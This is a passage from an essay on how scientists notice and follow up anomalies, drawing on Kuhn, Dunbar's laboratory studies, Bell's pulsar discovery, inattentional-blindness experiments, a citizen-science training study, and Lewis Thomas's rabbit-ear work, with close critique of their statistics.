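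Kuhn argues that X-rays shocked people because they violated expectations built into ordinary laboratory practice. Lord Kelvin called them a hoax, although no accepted theory ruled them out. Physicists all over Europe had assumed they knew what came out of their cathode-ray tubes. Now they had to shield their equipment with lead and repeat some of their earlier work.

Laboratory practice can also prevent an anomaly from appearing. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested the gas we now call oxygen with the standard test for "the goodness of air". They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Chemists knew from experience that ordinary air left one volume and any other gas left more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men identified it as a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident,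 Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. Until then the test had given the result he expected, so however well prepared he was, he had nothing surprising to notice.

### Surprises in working laboratories

Kuhn worked from historical records, but Dunbar studied scientists at work. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, taping their weekly meetings and interviewing researchers before and after. He relied mainly on the tapes because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed. *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (Dunbar, 1997) adds that the scientists had forgotten key parts of their reasoning within two days of a meeting and were surprised by the transcripts.

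Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker classified every result presented at four meetings of one laboratory. The laboratory's researchers presented six experiments with 70 conditions in total. They had predicted the result correctly in 22 conditions and incorrectly in 18, and had made no prediction in the other 30, which were exploratory. So 45 percent of their predictions failed. In Times Higher Education, Dunbar says that more than half of the experiments in his recordings produced unexpected results. The two figures are compatible because the first counts conditions and the second counts experiments, and an experiment with many conditions is more likely to produce at least one unexpected result.

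Scientists usually consider early on whether they made a mistake in the method. Dunbar found that they first try to classify a result under a concept they already have, which often lets them judge whether they did the experiment correctly. If the result does not fit, they look for a causal explanation, often by analogy with a related organism. They form a new concept only when both attempts fail. This order makes sense because checking a reagent takes much less work than revising a theory.

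In the four meetings, however, presenters did not stop at blaming the method, and they made little attempt to explain unexpected results away. The group had 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected results and 23 about the 22 expected ones, or about ten per unexpected result and one per expected result. Ten of the unexpected results were of a different kind from what the hypothesis predicted, and eight of those led to new hypotheses. The other eight unexpected results fitted the hypothesis but had, for example, a much larger effect than expected, and four of those led to new hypotheses.

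Whether researchers took a surprising result seriously depended on which belief it contradicted and how far the project had got. Early in a project, they paid attention to results that contradicted a core assumption of their field but ignored those that contradicted only an auxiliary hypothesis, one they had adopted just to get the experiment working. Late in a project, they paid attention to both. The blog post *how real science labs work* (2014) quotes Dunbar's finding that questions from others are a powerful way of changing a scientist's mind, particularly when the result is surprising and the scientist believes it is not an error.

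The same post quotes a finding that experienced scientists were less willing than beginners to hold on to a hypothesis. Dunbar suggests that scientists get used to unexpected results and develop ways of dealing with them. The card players did something like this on a small scale when they got faster after their first altered card.

The evidence is limited to four meetings of one very successful laboratory, which Dunbar and Baker chose because it had many unexpected results. The tapes also contain only surprises that somebody noticed and decided to present. They are good evidence of how scientists treat an anomaly once they have seen it, but they cannot be used to estimate how many went unnoticed.

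### How Jocelyn Bell found pulsars

Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who noticed the first pulsar, recounts the discovery in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1977), but warns that after eight or nine years it was difficult to remember everything accurately. In 1967 she, then Jocelyn Bell, was a PhD student at Cambridge under Antony Hewish, who had designed a radio telescope to find quasars, which are very distant and compact radio sources. Radio waves from a compact source flicker, or scintillate, as they pass through the gas streaming out from the sun, so a strongly flickering source might be a quasar.

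The telescope started work in July and produced 96 feet of paper chart a day. Bell analyzed all of it by eye. The group had decided not to use a computer at first, partly because they did not yet know how the telescope behaved and partly because it is hard to program a computer to recognize signals of different character, as a person can. After a few hundred feet she could recognize the two things that normally appeared on the charts, scintillating sources and interference from equipment on Earth.

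Six or eight weeks into her survey, Bell Burnell noticed what she called "scruff", which didn't look quite like a scintillating source or quite like interference. According to her later lecture slides, it took up a quarter of an inch of the 400 feet of chart needed to cover the sky once. She remembered seeing it in earlier recordings of the same patch of sky. It also appeared at night, when scintillation should have been at its weakest. Somebody without those three pieces of knowledge would have seen the scruff as just another of the chart's many wiggles.

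She and Hewish decided to record it again with the paper running faster, which would spread the signal out. For weeks she went to the observatory every day and recorded only noise. Then she skipped a day to attend a lecture, and the ordinary chart showed that the scruff had come back while she was away. On November 28 (the date in the University of Cambridge's *Journeys of Discovery*), she finally recorded the signal, a series of pulses one and a third seconds apart.

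Hewish first thought the pulses must be man-made, which Bell Burnell calls "a very sensible response in the circumstances". The pulses were much too fast for anything as large as a star. Bell Burnell did not know that, and because of what she calls "a truly remarkable depth of ignorance", she saw no reason why they could not come from one. Hewish was interested enough to come out and watch the next day, and luckily the pulses appeared again.

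The group then went through the other explanations:

- *Interference from earth.* The source kept sidereal time, which means that it returned about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do. Human activity follows the clock, unless the humans are other astronomers.
- *Reflections and satellites.* They considered and eliminated radar bouncing off the moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large corrugated metal building just south of the telescope.
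- *A fault in the telescope.* Two colleagues, Scott and Collins, detected the pulses with a different telescope and receiver.
- *Something in the solar system.* John Pilkington measured the dispersion of the signal, the delay of its lower frequencies as it crosses the thin gas between the stars. The source was far outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.
- *Another civilization.* Senders on a planet would be moving around their sun, which would make the interval between pulses lengthen and shorten. Hewish's timings showed only the earth's own motion.

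Shortly before Christmas, Bell was working through a chart of a different part of the sky when she thought she saw scruff again. She checked earlier recordings, found more of it and went out to the observatory in the early hours. The cold had affected the equipment, but she got it to work for the five minutes she needed. This source pulsed every 1.2 seconds. Two civilizations were unlikely to be signaling to the earth at the same time on the same improbable frequency, so a natural source now seemed much more probable. After the holiday she found two more pulsing sources.

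The second discovery took far less luck than the first. She now had a name for what she was looking for, "scruff", and went back through several miles of old charts to check for more. She now expected to find it, as a student who has already seen one red spade expects another.

### A middle distance from the field

Bell knew the charts very well and the physics of stars less well, and both helped her. Ross and colleagues describe a "goldilocks zone" between immersion in a field and distance from it. Only immersion lets an observer pick up subtle regularities, and Bell had seen the scruff several times before she investigated it. A surprising observation must also be close enough to what the observer understands to arouse curiosity and make sense. Observers who know too little have nothing to compare it with, and those too committed to existing ideas will explain it away.

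This picture is useful, but it puts two different things on one scale: how precisely an observer knows what to expect, and how much probability she keeps for explanations outside current theory. In the pen recorder example, the expert and her colleague could have had identical expectations about the 16 shapes and still disagreed about what the rare one meant. Dunbar's experienced biologists knew more than the beginners but gave up hypotheses more readily, which suggests that knowledge and commitment do not have to increase together.

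Bell's ignorance left her open to a possibility that an expert might have dismissed too early. But an expert can stay open to it deliberately, as Hewish did when he went to look at the pulses even though he thought they were man-made. Bell's case is therefore not a reason to learn less astrophysics. The two kinds of preparation can also come from different people. Hewish and his colleagues knew which explanations to test and how, and they had something to test because Bell, a student, had read the charts closely enough to be bothered by a quarter of an inch of them.

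## How hypotheses, tasks and training narrow what observers notice

Bell's task was to distinguish flickering sources from interference on her charts, so she had to deal with a bit of scruff that fit neither category. But many tasks give observers no reason to look at things that don't fit. People doing such tasks often miss unexpected things in plain view, which is called inattentional blindness.

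### Gorillas in a basketball game and a lung

The best-known demonstration comes from Simons and Chabris (1999), *Gorillas in our midst*. They showed 192 people, almost all undergraduates, a 75-second video of two teams of three players, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing its own basketball. Each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla costume took five seconds to walk through the game. Simons and Chabris then asked viewers up to four questions, the last of which named the gorilla or the umbrella. Still, 46 percent said they had not seen it.

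Viewers missed the unexpected visitor because they were counting passes. Neisser, who devised the umbrella version in the 1970s, found that people who just watched the screen always noticed the woman with the umbrella. Fewer viewers noticed the visitor when the count was harder. Of those who kept separate totals for bounced and thrown passes, 45 percent noticed, compared with 64 percent of those who kept a single total.

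It also mattered which team people were watching. The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of those following the black team noticed it, but only 27 percent of those following the white team. So a task does not dull attention evenly. An unexpected thing has a better chance if it resembles what the observer is looking for, or perhaps if it differs from what she is ignoring, since the experiment could not separate the two. (The famous clip in which the gorilla stops to thump its chest was an extra condition with twelve viewers, six of whom missed it.)

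Forgetting probably doesn't explain why people fail to report the gorilla. In an experiment that Simons and Chabris recount, Becklen and Cervone stopped the video while the umbrella woman was still on screen, and only 7 percent of viewers had noticed her. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, reports newer evidence of some awareness even in people who did not knowingly see the unexpected object. This awareness matters for theories of perception, but researchers cannot follow up on something they do not know they saw.

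Counting passes takes no special skill, so Drew, Võ and Wolfe tried a similar test on experts in 2013. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths, and put a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last set. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), 20 of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, as did all 25 people without medical training who did the same search. More than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

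In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues tested whether radiologists miss unexpected findings that matter medically, unlike a gorilla, which they can reasonably ignore. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Sixty-six percent missed the mass and 30 percent missed the lymph nodes. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and only one (3 percent) missed the mass.

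Hults and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the follow-up had a list of possible findings, so they knew to look for a breast mass. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a broader task helps people notice what they don't expect. It does show that the mass was easy to see and that radiologists know what one looks like, even though most of those searching for nodules missed it.

### A gorilla in a dataset

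Scientists often analyze data with a particular question in mind, which may work like counting passes. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students a made-up dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, in separate files for men and women. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a gorilla waving. Some students received three hypotheses to consider: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that women with a higher body mass index took fewer steps, and that men with a higher one took more. Yanai and Lercher also asked these students whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other students only "What do you conclude from the dataset?"

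Among 33 students, those without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8 and a p-value of 0.034. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). If 60 percent of the students without hypotheses had found the gorilla, their odds would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The other students' odds would be 1.5 / 4.8 = 0.31, a probability of 24 percent. The students without hypotheses would then have been two and a half times as likely to find it, which is still a large difference.

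With so few students, one or two different outcomes would probably have taken the result past the usual 5 percent threshold. Dropouts are another problem. In a count of 44 students, Yanai and Lercher found that those with hypotheses were more likely to skip the exercise or give up early. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it means the students who finished may have differed in more than the question they were answering.

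These students also failed in a different way from the people who watched the video. They could test all three hypotheses without plotting the data, and those who never plotted it had no gorilla to notice. They failed at exposure, one of the five steps from accident to explanation.

In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis. Even an informal look involves some guess about what might be interesting, and a statistical tool can detect only certain things. They also think the gorilla is a poor stand-in for a discovery. It is as irrelevant to health data as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to meteorology, and everybody recognizes a gorilla, while a new phenomenon is by definition unfamiliar. They compare the experimenters to magicians, who hide something, distract the audience and then reveal what it missed.

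In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher reply that a hypothesis is an idea somebody sets out to test. If the word covers every expectation, they argue, then all conscious activity involves hypotheses and the objection is trivially true. They wanted to know whether hypotheses distract people, so they don't consider the distraction a flaw in the design. They used the gorilla only to detect whether students had plotted the data, which any analyst should do.

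The two sides then argued over a case from the career of the physiologist Denis Noble, one of Felin's co-authors. In 1979, colleagues of Noble's reported a current in heart cells that behaved so strangely that the laboratory called it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher say that nobody had set out to test for anything strange. In *Data bias*, Felin and colleagues (2021) answer that the current was strange only in the context of a 1975 model of heart rhythm. The model led the researchers to expect that the current would reverse at a certain voltage. It did not reverse, but the same is true of many other currents that nobody considers strange.

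Noble's side is right about why the current seemed odd, and Warren's bacteria seemed odd for the same reason. But this is an argument for having expectations, which Yanai and Lercher never opposed. Their first article already said that a researcher needs a deep understanding of a field to recognize a pattern as surprising. They warned against doing only the analysis that one's question requires. Their experiment is modest evidence that students do this when they have a list of specific questions. It cannot show how often working scientists do this, or what they miss as a result.

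### What volunteers found with and without instructions

In *The training–discovery paradox*, Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that the training that makes citizen science volunteers accurate also makes them less likely to discover anything unexpected. Much of what they call training is task instruction, meaning rules about which features to look for and report in a given job.

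For their first study, Ogunseye and colleagues collected 206 discoveries that papers, announcements and blog posts had credited to volunteers on three platforms. Volunteers report bird sightings on eBird, report wildlife of all kinds on iNaturalist, and classify images and other data for many different projects on Zooniverse. Two coders sorted the discoveries by the training the platform had provided and by how well each matched the project's aims. Targeted discoveries were the kind the project set out to make. The researchers call an unexpected discovery "serendipitous" if it fell within the project's broader scope and "opportunistic" if it fell outside, although both would be serendipitous in the ordinary sense.

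| Training | Targeted | Unexpected, within scope | Outside scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 132 | 15 | 4 | 151 |
| Examples only | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| None | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |

Among volunteers who had rules, 87 percent of discoveries were targeted, compared with 44 percent among volunteers with no training. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The percentages are easy to misread, however. Volunteers with rules made 19 untargeted discoveries, only six fewer than volunteers with no training. These 19 are a small share of their total because they also made 132 targeted discoveries. If they had made only 20 targeted discoveries, nearly half of their total would have been untargeted, similar to the share for untrained volunteers. The table is therefore consistent with the rules adding many targeted discoveries without preventing any untargeted ones.

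To find out whether rules keep people from noticing the unexpected, we would need to know how many unexpected things each group could have noticed, or at least how many hours it spent looking. Ogunseye and colleagues acknowledge that they also don't know how many worthless observations the untrained volunteers reported along with the good ones.

The effects of training and platform also can't be separated. Ogunseye and colleagues call the two "closely aligned", but the numbers match exactly, both in total and for each type of discovery. Zooniverse accounts for 161 discoveries, the same number as the two trained groups combined, and eBird and iNaturalist together account for the 45 by untrained volunteers. So the comparison is between Zooniverse and two wildlife platforms, which differ from it in much more than training. A Zooniverse volunteer typically sees images that someone else has selected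 for a purpose, whereas a birdwatcher can choose where to go and what to look at.

Many birdwatchers on eBird have spent decades learning which birds to expect where, so "untrained" is a doubtful description of them, though it is true that the platform gave them no rules. One of the discoveries was the first confirmed breeding record of the painted bunting in Nova Scotia. A beginner would not have known that the bird was far from its usual breeding range. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *EOD*, a description of eBird's data, lists "observer variability" among the problems the project tries to measure and control. Ogunseye and colleagues also mention that contributors often choose projects based on prior expertise.

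Ogunseye and colleagues' opening example has a similar problem. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, noticed a strange cloud of gas while sorting galaxies by shape for Galaxy Zoo, a project on Zooniverse. They attribute her discovery partly to her lack of training in galaxy shapes. But the volunteers who reported nothing had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why she reported the cloud and they did not. The totals also suggest that every Zooniverse discovery counts as coming from a trained group, in which case hers is one of the five out-of-scope discoveries in those groups.

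### An experiment with imaginary insects

Ogunseye and colleagues could not separate the effects of training and platform in their records, so they also ran an experiment. They invented an insect called a Tyran, so that nobody could have seen one before. An insect is a Tyran if it has a short tail, a light blue body, two or three buttons on the body, blue wings, and one or two rings on the wings. Its antennae, the number of legs and the direction it faces do not matter.

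Sixty multimedia students at a university in Tabriz, Iran, were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. The rules group read the five criteria and could ask questions about them. The examples group studied five pictures of Tyrans without any criteria, and the untrained group got neither. Everyone then looked at the same 20 drawings in the same order and described each one aloud in answer to the question "What do you see?" Some drawings changed a defining feature, for example by making the body green, and others changed an irrelevant one, such as the shape of the antennae. The drawings also included background objects, such as a bird in the sky. Four drawings showed something that was not a Tyran at all.

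An eye tracker counted fixations, the times when a person's gaze rested on one spot for at least a fifth of a second.

| Average per drawing | Rules | Examples | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations on irrelevant features | 3.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Fixations on defining features | 9.6 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Fixations on background objects | 8.0 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| Reported a change in an irrelevant feature | 19% | 49% | 29% |
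| Reported a change in a defining feature | 50% | 49% | 39% |
| Remarks about background objects | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.85 |

The rules group made 34 percent fewer fixations on irrelevant features than the untrained group, 28 percent fewer on defining features and 21 percent fewer on background objects. Ogunseye and colleagues interpret this as attention moving away from useful places, and add that the rules group made more eye movements per fixation in the empty parts of the drawings. A simpler possibility is that the rules group finished sooner and spent the rest of the 40 seconds looking at nothing in particular. The higher ratio fits either explanation, since it could come from more eye movements or from fewer fixations.

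The viewing times are less reliable. If a fixation lasts at least 200 milliseconds, 3.8 fixations must take at least 760 milliseconds, but the reported average total for the same features is 62. Either the units or the calculation must be wrong, so the fixation counts are better evidence, assuming the same error didn't affect them.

Looking less did not clearly lead to reporting less. The rules group mentioned changes in irrelevant features on 19 percent of the drawings that had them and the untrained group on 29 percent, but with 20 people in each group, a gap of this size could well be chance (p = 0.30). Ogunseye and colleagues write in their discussion that the rules group reported fewer such changes, but the data support this only in comparison with the examples group. The rules group did slightly better on defining features, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.065).

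The strongest result is that untrained people made more than twice as many remarks about background objects as people with rules. Ogunseye and colleagues found the same when they repeated the experiment with 84 students in Newfoundland, who wrote their answers down and had no eye tracker. Students with rules made 1.10 remarks per drawing about the background, and untrained students made 2.71. The difference between these two groups in reporting irrelevant changes was again too small to rule out chance, although hardly anyone wrote about such changes.

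It is less clear why people with rules left out the background. They may not have noticed it, or they may have assumed that someone who had just taught them about Tyrans wanted to hear only about Tyrans. Ogunseye and colleagues concede that their design can't separate these explanations, and suggest that the distinction between "didn't see" and "didn't think it mattered" may be false. The project misses the information either way, but the remedy depends on the reason. If people see the bird and don't mention it, one more sentence in the instructions might be enough to get them to report it. The experiment did not test such a sentence, so it cannot support the paper's claim that the limit on discovery "cannot be overcome by instruction or motivation".

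The experiment also doesn't support the claim that adding more observers can't make up for what training removes. Suppose each untrained volunteer has a 5 percent chance of reporting some oddity, and that rules reduce this by a third, to 3.3 percent. If 40 volunteers see the same image and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87 percent without the rules and 1 − 0.967⁴⁰ = 74 percent with them. Having many observers therefore makes up for most of the loss. Adding observers would be useless only if the rules made all of them overlook the same thing, and the effects in the experiment were much weaker than that.

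### Describing a new thing by what it lacks

Ogunseye and colleagues think training also interferes with how observers describe something new. They call the effect "classification transference", in which observers describe the new thing in terms of a category they have learned ("it doesn't have blue wings") rather than by its own features ("it has red spots").

To measure this, they took each of the four drawings that were not Tyrans, counted the remarks that it wasn't a Tyran or lacked a Tyran feature, and subtracted the remarks about features it did have. A higher score means more reliance on the learned category. The averages were −0.50 for the rules group, −0.66 for the examples group and −1.49 for the untrained group. Both trained groups differed significantly from the untrained one.

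All three averages are negative, so people in every group mostly described what was in front of them. The comparison is unfair to the trained groups. A person who says "not a Tyran, brown patterns, long legs" scores −1, while someone who says only "brown patterns, long legs" scores −2, although both have described the new object equally well. Untrained people had never heard of a Tyran and could hardly say that something wasn't one. The rules group and the untrained group differ by 0.99, about what one such remark per drawing would produce. Ogunseye and colleagues report only the difference between the two counts, so readers can't tell whether trained people actually said less about the new objects. The Newfoundland experiment did not retest this result.

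Even if the effect is real, it may not be a bad thing. Bell also began by describing her scruff as neither of the two familiar things on her charts, and that was enough for her and Hewish to decide to record it again. "Not a Tyran" becomes a problem later, when somebody wants to search old records for more examples and has no description to go by. The best report would include both what the thing is not and what it looks like.

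### Preparation and task instruction

Pasteur said that chance favors only prepared minds, whereas Ogunseye and colleagues found that training narrows what people look at. These claims are compatible because preparation differs from task instruction. Preparation is general knowledge of what is normal in a field, which helps an observer recognize something unusual. Task instructions affect whether she looks at it and whether she thinks it is worth mentioning.

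The probability that someone reports an oddity is then a product of three terms:

P(report) = P(look) × P(find it odd | look) × P(mention it | find it odd)

Some invented figures show how the terms can trade off.

| | Looks at it | Finds it odd | Mentions it | Reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, no instruction | 80% | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| Expert, narrow instruction | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9% |
| Expert, no instruction | 80% | 60% | 90% | 43% |

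Here the instruction reduces the number of oddities the expert reports by about four-fifths, but she still reports more than twice as many as the novice. A project that wanted more surprises would do better to remove the instruction than to replace its experts with novices.

A gorilla in a lung scan is a poor test of preparation. Almost anyone who sees what the shape is will know it doesn't belong there, so the experiments mostly measure attention. The scruff that Jocelyn Bell noticed in her telescope's chart recordings would be a better test.

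The breast mass comes closer to separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of the task, because the radiologists all knew enough to recognize it but were given different tasks. Williams and colleagues found that among the 50 who searched for nodules, experience did not predict who missed the mass, so preparation seems to have helped little when the task was to look for something else.

The examples group in the Tyran experiment had something like preparation without instruction. These students had seen what a Tyran normally looks like, but had no rules about which features counted. They reported more changes in irrelevant features than either of the other groups, in both Tabriz and Newfoundland. The scoring arguably favored them, because a "change" meant a difference from the training pictures, which the untrained group had never seen. But preparation does give observers something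 to compare with. The result is promising, though the students had only a few minutes to become familiar with an imaginary insect.

If preparation worked only by helping people notice things, experts should notice more than novices whenever the unexpected thing belongs to their field. The evidence for this is thin. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 samples with 1,153 people and found that 62 percent of novices and 56 percent of experts missed the unexpected object. The odds ratio was 1.33 in the experts' favor, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28, so experts could be somewhat worse than novices or a good deal better. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference.

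The average combines opposite results. In a simulated traffic stop, 33 percent of experienced police officers and 58 percent of trainees missed a gun on the dashboard. But when anesthesiologists and medical students watched a video of a simulated operation, 68 percent of the anesthesiologists missed unexpected problems, such as the patient's head moving, compared with 39 percent of the students.

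A study of fingerprint analysts suggests why expertise can hurt. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked analysts and novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. For half of the participants it covered most of a print and consisted of slightly thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed this gorilla, but only two of 20 analysts did, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on the prints and were much better at matching them. Ridges thicken whenever someone presses harder, so analysts learn to ignore thickness. With a small gorilla at the edge of the print, there was no significant difference. (Nor was there one for the large gorilla if only people who mentioned it without prompting count.)

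Preparation and instruction are not entirely distinct. An analyst who has matched prints for ten years ignores out of habit the features she was once told to ignore. Experience probably predicts so little in these studies because it includes both knowledge of what is normal, which helps, and habits of disregarding whatever the job doesn't require, which may not.

Asking people to report anything else of interest may not stop an instruction from narrowing what they notice. Yanai and Lercher asked the students with hypotheses whether they could conclude anything else, and those students were still less likely to find the gorilla than those without. Warning people about a particular surprise can also make them miss others. In *But did you see the gorilla?*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel to the basketball video, made for viewers who were expecting a gorilla. They watched for it so intently that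 they overlooked other unexpected events.

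## Time, money and permission to follow up a surprise

An observer may notice an anomaly in a moment but need months to follow it up, and that time can already be promised to other work. Follow-up therefore depends partly on slack, which means time, money or equipment not committed to an assigned task. The two scientists in Barber and Fox's 1958 comparison differed in their follow-up.

### The floppy-eared rabbits

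The two scientists were Lewis Thomas of New York University and Aaron Kellner of Cornell University Medical College. Both had injected rabbits with papain, a protein-digesting enzyme from papaya, and both saw the rabbits' ears flop. Barber and Fox read about Thomas's rabbits in a newspaper, then interviewed both men. They described the outcome as "serendipity gained" for Thomas and "serendipity lost" for Kellner (McCay-Peet and Wells, *Serendipity in the Sciences*, 2017).

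Both men were interested in how rheumatic fever, a complication of streptococcal infection, damages the heart. One idea was that protein-digesting enzymes do the damage, so each man injected them into animals. This worked for Kellner. Papain regularly killed patches of heart muscle in his rabbits, with damage visible within six hours. *Myocardial Necrosis Produced in Animals by Means of Crystalline Streptococcal Proteinase* (Kellner and Robertson, 1954) then reported similar damage in rabbits, guinea pigs and mice from an enzyme that streptococci themselves make. These results gave Kellner good reason to keep studying hearts.

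Thomas was less lucky. *Lewis Thomas and droopy rabbit ears* (Bashyam, 2007) reports that none of his enzymes produced the lesions he wanted. The ears were his only interesting result, and he spent days examining thin slices of them under the microscope but saw nothing wrong. He told Barber and Fox that he then dropped the question because he was busy with another problem that was going well and had used all the rabbits he could afford.

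Neither man suspected cartilage, the tissue that keeps a rabbit's ears up. Thomas thought of it as a "quiet, inactive tissue". Kellner told Barber and Fox that he had been thinking about muscle and that cartilage had never occurred to him.

Thomas came back to the ears in 1955, when he was teaching pathology to second-year medical students. Weissmann (2004), in *Lewis Thomas*, describes how he took a rabbit out of its cage and asked the class whether they noticed anything. They didn't until he put an untreated rabbit next to it. They asked what papain did and whether the cartilage was wilting, and he could not tell them. (Weissmann puts the first papain injections in Thomas's years at Johns Hopkins, in the late 1940s, while Bashyam dates them to 1954, so the puzzle had waited either for several years or for about one.)

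This time Thomas cut slices of both treated and normal ears. He had left out the normal ears before, which he called the part of the story he was "most ashamed of". The cells in the treated ears were fine, but most of the matrix, the stiff material between the cells, had disappeared. He had missed this earlier because the treated slices looked healthy on their own. Even with the right comparison, the work took 250 rabbits and hundreds of slices.

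His other research had meanwhile stalled. Cortisone, a new drug that reduced inflammation in patients, had caused the reaction in his rabbits that he expected it to suppress. He could therefore justify studying the rabbits' ears as a way to find out how cortisone works, although he later admitted that he did the experiments because they were amusing.

Thomas published the results in 1956 in *Reversible Collapse of Rabbit Ears After Intravenous Papain*. Less than 5 milligrams of crude papain made the ears of a one-kilogram rabbit collapse completely within a day. The ears recovered after three or four days, as the matrix returned. Cartilage in the joints and windpipe lost its matrix too. When Thomas blocked the blood supply to one ear for 15 minutes during the injection, that ear stayed up, which suggests that the active substance reached the cartilage through the blood and did not circulate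 for long. Cortisone kept the ears limp, possibly by slowing the production of new matrix. The results showed that cartilage is an active tissue that can lose most of its matrix and rebuild it in days.

Thomas still did not know which ingredient of the crude extract made the ears collapse, because purified papain enzyme did not have that effect. Bashyam therefore overstates the 1956 results when he says Thomas had proved that a protein-digesting enzyme can damage cartilage. Thomas went on to ask whether the body's own enzymes can destroy tissue in the same way, and that question led to work on the joint damage in rheumatoid arthritis. McCay-Peet and Wells describe his discovery as one about rheumatic fever, but that was only the problem he had started with.

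The case is close to a controlled comparison. Both men worked at medical schools in New York, saw the same effect of the same enzyme and thought cartilage uninteresting. Kellner evidently had animals to work with. The clearest difference is that his main project was succeeding, so working on the ears meant taking time away from a promising result.

Comparing Thomas's two attempts is even more informative, because his curiosity and most of his knowledge were also the same. He first gave up when his other work was going well and he was short of rabbits, then found the answer after that work had stalled and he had more rabbits. But by then he had also begun teaching, and for the class he had to put a treated rabbit beside a normal one, which was the step missing from his first attempt. We can't tell from this one case whether more time and rabbits would have been enough without the teaching.

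The reasons Thomas and Kellner gave also deserve some caution. Dunbar found that scientists soon forget how they reasoned, and the two men were explaining decisions from years earlier, knowing how things had turned out.

### What it costs to follow a surprise

Thomas had begun his work on rheumatic fever on Guam after the war ended in August 1945, when his naval research unit had no official tasks left for him but plenty of unused equipment and laboratory animals. He injected rabbits with a mixture of streptococci and ground-up heart tissue. They died within two weeks, with heart damage that looked like rheumatic fever, while rabbits that received only one of the two ingredients stayed healthy. Weissmann says Thomas was entirely confident that he had solved the problem, but the surprising result did not hold up.

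Back in New York he tested hundreds of rabbits but could not repeat the result, and he failed again at Johns Hopkins. He wondered whether some earlier exposure had sensitized the rabbits on Guam, which eventually led him to test enzymes, including papain. The false lead had some value, but biographers would have little reason to mention it if the rabbits' ears had not flopped.

Most anomalies probably don't lead to a discovery. As an invented example, suppose a researcher publishes four ordinary papers in 48 working weeks, and each anomaly takes two weeks to investigate. She then gives up a sixth of a paper for each anomaly. If one anomaly in 100 leads to a discovery, she gives up about 17 papers per discovery, and the discovery has to be worth more than that. If her main project has stalled and she is publishing at half her usual rate, she gives up about eight papers per discovery.

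This explains why Thomas dropped the ears when his time was valuable and returned to them when it was not. By the same reasoning, Kellner may have been right to keep studying hearts, given what he knew.

A quick first check can reduce the time much further. Following up 100 anomalies at ten working days each takes 1,000 days. Suppose a one-day check exposes 90 of the 99 false ones and never rejects the real one. The checks take 100 days and the ten remaining anomalies take another 100, for a total of 200 days, or a little more than the time three papers take. The droopy ears would have passed such a check because they drooped every time, but the result from Guam would have failed it as soon as Thomas changed laboratories.

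A delay also does little harm if the evidence survives. Thompson and Copeland (2023), in *Serendipity in research and development*, recommend that organizations keep all their research output, including results with no obvious use, now that digital storage is cheap. They admit that searching this output and judging what is valuable remains a problem. An organization that keeps its records can therefore postpone the follow-up, as Bell did when she went back through old charts for more scruff, but someone must eventually have time to do it.

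### Controlled sloppiness

Follow-up is quicker if the observer can work out what was different about the odd result. Max Delbrück, a physicist who turned to biology, recommended "limited sloppiness", which his collaborator Salvador Luria called "controlled sloppiness". In effect, they wanted to encourage the kind of accident that Yaqub calls error-borne. Luria, whom Yaqub quotes, reasoned that a somewhat untidy experiment allows unexpected results to appear, and that an experimenter who knows what was untidy can trace the result back to it.

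Delbrück's example was the discovery that light revives bacteria damaged by ultraviolet radiation. Many scientists had irradiated bacteria, or the viruses that infect them, and counted the survivors. Careful workers always kept the light in the room the same, so their counts agreed and they could not see that light made any difference. Priestley had a similar problem when he always mixed his gases in the standard proportions.

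Albert Kelner (not the Kellner who worked with rabbits) and Renato Dulbecco worked less carefully. They left plates in different parts of the laboratory and sometimes had the water bath near a window. Kelner's survival counts varied enormously. He considered what else had varied, realized that some of his bottles got more light than others, and tested light on its own. Far more cells survived in the light than in the dark. Biologists later worked out that ultraviolet radiation fuses neighboring units of DNA, and that an enzyme uses the energy of visible light to separate them.

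The sloppiness helped because Kelner could identify the uncontrolled factor and then vary it deliberately. If he had been careless about five factors, such as light, temperature and the age of the cells, and each could take two values, there would have been 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Without a record of which plate had which combination, he would have had only a set of inconsistent numbers. More sloppiness also adds random variation, which can hide a real effect.

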